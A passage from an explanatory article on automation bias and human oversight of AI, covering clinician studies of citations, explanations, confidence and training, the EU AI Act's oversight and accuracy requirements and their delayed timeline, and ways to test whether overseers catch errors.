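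Adding a person to a system is likely to help most when the person knows something the system doesn't, or can tell which of its outputs are wrong. If the system is better at the task, the person's unaided second opinion may add more errors than it removes.

### Citations, explanations, confidence and warnings

Designers have tried to help people recognise wrong outputs by showing more information with every output. In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations gave physicians useful evidence. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Physicians whose first answer was wrong also adopted a correct answer from CORA more often if they thought a source supported it (76.9% against 34.0%).

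But wrong answers were also more persuasive when they appeared to have support. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they saw some. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves. Some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already convinced them, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds.

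Explanations of an AI's advice offer limited protection when the advice is wrong. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce the harm. *AI Consilium* cites work in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors.

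In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that displaying a system's confidence can help people decide when to trust it, but may not improve their decisions. They suggested that people also need knowledge the system lacks to correct its mistakes. People's own confidence is also a poor guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when the tool was switched on, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

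General warnings and training don't seem to be enough either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Deliberate errors in the model's advice on three of six cases still lowered their diagnostic scores by about 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the effect, but it did not remove it.

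Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice looks more promising. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports the effect in its title from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. The method doesn't protect people completely, since the physicians who used CORA also answered first and still abandoned some right answers. It also requires the person to do the whole task, so although it may raise c in the checking rule, it raises k too.

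### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and resist errors and attacks. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure, but Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. A single average could also hide a high error rate for one group, although Article 13 requires information about performance on specific groups "when appropriate".

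The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that develop AI systems to make human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

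None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, says that delays to technical standards and national supervision had made compliance harder than expected. By October, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The regulation also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

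The experiments give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias will prevent it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable this awareness, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the requirement as a duty to display a notice. They also point out that the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and the working environment. That organisation has a separate duty to assign competent overseers, but overseers also need time, authority and a real opportunity to intervene.

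Enforcement will be difficult because a single mistake doesn't show that an overseer was biased, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that a provider might comply by encouraging overseers to doubt the system. This could lead them to reject more correct outputs, the second kind of mistake in the extended checking rule.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess oversight. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers have had training and that a stop button exists. This takes few resources but doesn't show that anyone notices errors. Alternatively, researchers could test whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs. That takes far more resources, and the results may not apply to another workplace or an updated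 system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using experiments where a checklist leaves doubt.

For high-stakes uses, the experiments seem worth running. An organisation could insert outputs it knows are wrong among ordinary ones, then count how many its staff catch and how many correct outputs they reject. If they caught 34% of errors instead of 90%, the break-even error rate in the first example would rise from 2.2% to 5.9%, even if they never rejected a correct output. The inserted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, including any that fall mainly on one group, or the test would overstate how well the staff catch errors.
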